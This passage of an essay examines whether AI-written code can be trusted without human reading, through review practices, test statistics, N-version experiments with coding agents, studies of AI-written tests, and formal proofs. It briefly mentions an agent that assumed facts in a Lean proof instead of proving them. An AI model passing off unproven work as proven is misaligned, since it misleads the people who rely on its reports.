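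### Smaller changes, better records and tests of understanding

Smaller changes are easier to review. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and seven of Oertel's participants now ask AI for less code at a time. jedi.be recommends smaller batches where a mistake would do the most damage. But splitting code into smaller changes can hide a fault that arises only when two of them combine. Dividing 44,000 lines into 110 changes of 400 lines also still leaves 147 hours of reading, so managers would have to limit the total amount of code as well.

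Provenance records show where software came from. Systems such as in-toto and Sigstore use digital signatures to show that a step took place and who or what carried it out. A firm could also record which model and version wrote each routine, and from what prompt. If a model was found to omit jitter regularly, the firm could find every routine that might have the fault. But as Farrag and Saber point out, these systems do not establish that a person reviewed the change.

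Farrag and Saber also mapped who is responsible for the work of four coding agents at nine points, from assigning a task to releasing the code. Two of the agents require a person to act before a merge, and one only advises it. The fourth can approve changes itself if they fall below a risk level that somebody has set. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes and records an approval. A firm could use such a map to make someone responsible for every change, but it would still not know whether that person understood the change.

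A firm has to ask its staff to find out whether they still understand the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects proposals from software practitioners for doing this. One is to audit regularly whether team members know what a feature is for, why it is designed the way it is and how they could change it. Another is to count how many of a system's rules nobody can give a reason for. The study warns against using the results to judge individuals, which would give staff a reason to memorise answers.

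Airports keep their baggage screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. A firm could similarly plant known faults among the changes awaiting review, as long as an automatic block stopped them from going live. Managers would learn how many faults their reviewers catch, and the reviewers might become less complacent.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A large bank could go further and test the competing views. It would randomly assign teams of engineers to three groups, and for six months AI agents would write changes to a realistic copy of its payment system. In the first group, reviewers would have to explain each change without AI help before approving it. In the second, they would review changes in the ordinary way. In the third, nobody would read the code, and the bank would merge any change that passed its tests and an AI review.

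Researchers would plant a realistic fault, such as a retry that creates a new payment reference, in about one change in 50. To distinguish reliably between a group that catches 67% of faults and one that catches 80%, they would need about 180 planted faults per group, which means about 9,000 changes per group. They would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the changes. A study of this size is too large for most universities, but Citigroup already uses AI to review code on a far larger scale.

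At the end, the researchers would make the system send payments twice, without warning the teams. Each team would have two hours to find the cause, identify the affected payments and restart the system safely. All the teams could use AI at first, but half the teams in each group would lose access after 30 minutes, as might happen in a wider outage.

If the teams that had never read the code did as well as those that could explain it, the bank would have little reason to require people to understand code before approving it. If they did well only while they had AI, the bank would need a dependable backup model or some engineers who knew the system. If the teams that had to explain every change did much better, the requirement would be justified. The bank would also learn how many lines a day people can review this way, and could limit its agents to writing that many.

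## What tests and proofs can show about unread code

In the third group of that experiment, nobody would read the code, and the bank would rely on tests and an AI review. Arithmetic partly determines how much the bank could trust clean test results, and the answer is very different for a payment routine than for a pacemaker.

### The rule of three

Suppose a routine goes wrong with probability p each time it runs, and one run does not affect the next. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After many clean runs, a high value of p becomes hard to believe. Statisticians commonly rule out any value that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies this equation:

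(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the routine fails less than 3 times in 1,000, whether or not anyone has read the code.

If a bank wants no more than one wrong payment in ten million, it needs about 30 million test payments without an error. At 1,000 payments a second, the test would take just over eight hours. But a bank that handles ten million payments a day could meet this target and still send a wrong payment every day, and settlement finality may prevent it from recovering the money.

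Aircraft makers have a much harder target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, testers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, makes a similar calculation for a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

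One failure in a billion hours is a reasonable standard for a pacemaker. If a million patients had the same model, one of their devices would still fail about every six weeks. Those patients would use the devices for a total of three billion hours in about four months, so the manufacturer could have its evidence soon after release, but only by testing the device on patients.

Simulation offers a way round this. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for a slow system if they can run it much faster than in real life. A pacemaker is a good candidate because it handles only about one heartbeat a second. Computers that together simulated 100 million heartbeats a second would cover three billion hours of operation in about 30 hours.

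### Whether the trials resemble real use

The formula holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the program will run. Suppose a manufacturer simulates a million pacemakers for 30 days each, starting every clock at zero. The resulting 720 million hours without a failure seem to limit the failure rate to about four in a billion hours. But if the routine has the clock fault that appears after 49.7 days, every real device could still stop in its eighth week. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure rate changes over time, testers must start the program in random states from its whole period of use. Starting each clock at a random value would reveal this fault almost at once, but testers have to realise that the starting value matters.

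Payment tests have the same weakness. If the network loses one confirmation in 50 million, 30 million realistic trials will probably include no lost confirmations and so never run the code that resends a payment. Testers should cut the connection on purpose, but those tests do not represent ordinary use, so the 3/n formula does not apply to them.

Large programs often contain rare faults like these. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They also give figures for a military control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The developers had already fixed the faults that caused failures most often, so the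 remaining ones took longer to find and fixing them improved reliability less.

A tester may have other grounds for confidence, such as the record of the people or tools that wrote the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that this kind of confidence grows slowly. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that had written 50 excellent pulse routines would have a 51 in 52 chance of writing the next one equally well, and about a 2% risk of failing to. A new version of the model may behave differently, in which case the count starts again.

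Safety engineers have long known about these limits. IEC 61508, the standard for industrial equipment, recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that even expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable often turn out to be wrong.

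### Changing the code after the tests

Strictly, a test result is evidence only about the version that the tester ran. Suppose that after the bank completes its 30 million trials, an agent tidies the payment routine and moves the line that creates the payment reference into the retry loop. None of those trials tested the new version, which pays twice whenever a confirmation goes missing.

A repair can make a program worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase unreliability by an "unbounded" amount, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*. One of its tools crashed for a user, who asked Claude for help. Claude identified a complicated function as the cause and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced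 results. The original function had been correct, and the crash was caused by two files whose names differed only in capital letters.

Some engineers use a reliability growth model to carry evidence over from one version to the next. They plot how the failure rate has fallen with each repair and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six repairs. They estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for aircraft, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

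The bank can repeat the overnight trials before each release, though this becomes awkward if agents change the code many times a day. Repeating trials does not help a pacemaker manufacturer whose best evidence comes from years of use in patients. That evidence still applies after a change only if the manufacturer can show that the change does not affect the pulse routine. An engineer who understands the program, or a proof, may be able to show this.

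### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A firm with weak tests could have a second AI model check the first model's code, but this would help little if both models made the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to guard against human programmers' mistakes in a similar way, through "N-version programming", in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions is wrong on one input in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in 100 million. If they all share the same mistakes, the majority answer will be wrong about as often as a single version.

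In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether errors in separately written versions of a program were unrelated. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

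Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the students had made identical mistakes. One part of the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if the other two points are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to correct. The version by the programmer with the most experience of such systems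 also shared several faults with other versions.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem and did not conclude that the method was useless. But Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. They add that no experiment could show that versions of aircraft software fail independently, because the versions might fail together too rarely for anyone to observe it in a thousand years.

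### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with five AI coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts at the original specification. Forty-eight passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were unrelated.

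Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far bigger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from most of the agents, so using a different supplier did not guarantee avoiding it.

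Voting still reduced failures. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. The worst version failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one version in a group had made, but not those that two versions shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was less than half of what unrelated errors would have allowed, and about a quarter when one model wrote all five. The best pair of models did no better than the best model alone. Most of the models were small or already old, but the advantage of mixing models appeared for all twelve.

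### When AI also writes the tests

An AI model can repeat a mistake from its code in its tests, because writing a test also requires working out the right answer. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description before any code existed caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

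*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines why such tests miss bugs. It separates two things a test must do: make the program go wrong and detect that it has. On about 6,000 of the harder faults, AI-written tests made the program go wrong in roughly a third of cases but detected the error in only 1% to 2%, because the expected answers were wrong too. For example, if an agent pays out at 18:01 despite the new cut-off, its test may include a payment at 18:01 but list "paid" as the correct result.

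The usual measures of test quality do not reveal this. Many firms track coverage, the share of the code their tests run. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests caught the fault. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of such tests exposed the fault, and many confirmed the wrong behaviour.

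Other results are more encouraging. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), Hamidi and Konstantinou gave AI models relevant material from Python projects and had them write tests. Those tests caught 69% of 29 real faults, compared with 17% for the projects' existing tests. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because faults that a project's own tests can catch are usually fixed before anyone records them as bugs. However, the study used mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

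A firm can reduce the problem by having tests written before the code and from the specification alone, preferably by a different model. StrongDM's hidden scenarios do part of this. This doesn't help if the specification is unclear, because both models may fill the gap in the same way. For a short list of critical cases, such as a payment at exactly 18:00, people can write the expected answers themselves.

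### How sound AI-generated code is now

In Ron's experiment, 27 of the 48 accepted programs made no mistakes in a million tests. In 1986, only 6 of the 27 programs written by students did as well, and the students' average failure rate was nearly twice as high. On this problem, good agents are at least as reliable as those students were. But the specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it. Also, 21 of the 69 attempts were rejected before the main test because they weren't good enough.

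Most faults in AI-generated code are easy to find. Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs and set aside 43,272 because almost any test would have exposed the fault. The remaining faults may differ from human ones. Testers often judge their tests by planting small errors in code and counting how many the tests catch. Hamidi and colleagues found that tests good at catching planted errors were not much better than other tests at catching the models' own errors, so a firm that relies on this measure could be overconfident in its tests.

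Security is harder to test, because an attacker looks for inputs that no ordinary user would try. In December 2025 Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 tasks, taken from real projects, in which human programmers had once introduced a security flaw. One agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the tasks but secure code for only 10.5%. That model is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that working code can often be insecure.

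Older studies go out of date just as quickly. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. Their programs were 52 to 69 lines long and had 13 to 67 violations each. Most of the violations were matters of form that a checking program finds automatically, and ChatGPT corrected one as soon as Umer pointed it out. The program with the fewest violations did not compile, so the number of violations was not a good measure of whether the code worked.

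Aitel and Geer complained in *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025) that the industry had no useful way to measure whether AI-generated code was safer or riskier than human code. The 2026 studies measure this better for small exercises, but they do not show how often agents' code fails in a bank or a medical device.

### Proving the pulse requirement

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets its specification. The proof covers every case, so nobody has to choose which trials to run. For the pacemaker, an engineer first writes the requirement as an exact property: the time since the last heartbeat or pulse never exceeds 1,000 milliseconds.

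The engineer also needs a model of everything the property depends on. In a simple model, time moves in one-millisecond steps. At each step the clock goes up by one, or returns to zero if it has reached its highest value, 4,294,967,295. The model allows the pacemaker either to sense a heartbeat or not, and the code then decides whether to send a pulse.

A checker can then establish the property by confirming that it is true when the device starts and that no step can change it from true to false. Together, these two checks cover every possible sequence of heartbeats, however long the device runs.

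The faulty routine fails the second stage. Suppose the last heartbeat came when the clock read 4,294,966,800. The routine adds 1,000 and waits for 4,294,967,800, which the clock never reaches. Many checkers would show the engineer this case. The correct routine subtracts the time of the last beat from the current time, and adds 4,294,967,296 if the result is negative. When the clock has returned to zero and reached 504, this gives 504 − 4,294,966,800 + 4,294,967,296, which is 1,000, so the pulse arrives on time.

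But the model has to match the real device. Trail of Bits asked three leading AI models to translate a small C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three ignored that numbers in C, unlike those in Python, have a maximum size. If an agent made the same mistake while modelling the pacemaker, the clock in the model would never return to zero, and the faulty routine would pass.

The property also has to express everything that matters. A routine that sent a pulse every millisecond would satisfy this one and could kill the patient. The engineer therefore needs a second property, that no pulse comes less than 1,000 milliseconds after the last beat or pulse. Even if both properties are proved, muscle noise could stop the pulses, because the proof is about the heartbeats the device senses, and the device can mistake the noise for heartbeats.

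### AI models that write proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof of seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof needed around 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C, and the project took specialists about 20 person-years.

AI models have made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for "vericoding", in which a model receives a specification and has to write both the program and its proof. Existing models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in many steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the writer must usually supply more of the proof. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success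 rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Larger programs soon followed. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The new version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then used an AI agent to test the program on many damaged files. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that all compiled Lean programs rely on, as well as a way to crash a file reader that nobody had proved anything about.

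Pedro Fonseca and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2017, when they found 16 faults in three human-written verified systems. The faults were in the specifications, the tools and the unverified code around the proofs, and none was in the parts the proofs covered.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence that people can trust a proof nobody has read comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

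At 300 lines an hour, one person would need almost 30 years of full-time work to read the proof. Nobody had to, because Lean accepts a proof only if a small central program, the kernel, can confirm every step. People still need to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions. Lean can print that list, which would expose an agent that had assumed the missing facts instead of proving them, as Philipp's did. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used separate computer checks to confirm the original proof and a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared five days later.

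A program can have the same kind of proof. If an agent proves that its pulse routine satisfies both timing properties, the manufacturer can know this without reading the routine or the proof. The people who would replace understanding with evidence are right on this point.

### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never give people the confidence in programs that they give in mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull.

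Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, called an early version of "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought programmers could keep proofs manageable by developing them together with the code. Other defenders answered that a machine can check dull steps as carefully as interesting ones. The Riemann proof largely settles this part of the dispute, since Lean's community certified it within a day, before anyone could have read it through.

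A second argument by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis has lasted better. People's wishes for a program are informal, but a specification has to be formal, and no proof can show that the specification correctly captures the wishes. The philosopher James Fetzer extended this argument in 1988, saying that a proof applies to an abstract model of a program, whereas a real program runs on a physical machine that may not behave like the model. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proofs, because better proof tools would not remove it.

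### Specifications that leave out the danger

A software specification is usually much longer than the Riemann hypothesis, which fits in one sentence. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its main specification alone had about 4,900 lines. The people who need a specification may also never have agreed on what it should contain, whereas mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states for more than 160 years, and nothing outside mathematics can make it the wrong statement to prove.

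A correct proof can therefore leave the worst errors undetected. An agent could prove that the bank's debits always equal its credits, even if the routine paid a supplier twice. It could also prove that the photo company's deletion routine removes a customer from every database on a list, but her email address would remain in a log that nobody had listed.

A firm could ask several AI models to help find such omissions, by suggesting dangers that a specification ignores or by writing a harmful program that satisfies it, such as the routine that sends a pulse every millisecond. But the models may all miss the same danger. An engineer who had read every line of the code might also have missed the rule about muscle noise, which comes from people who have seen how pacemakers behave in patients.
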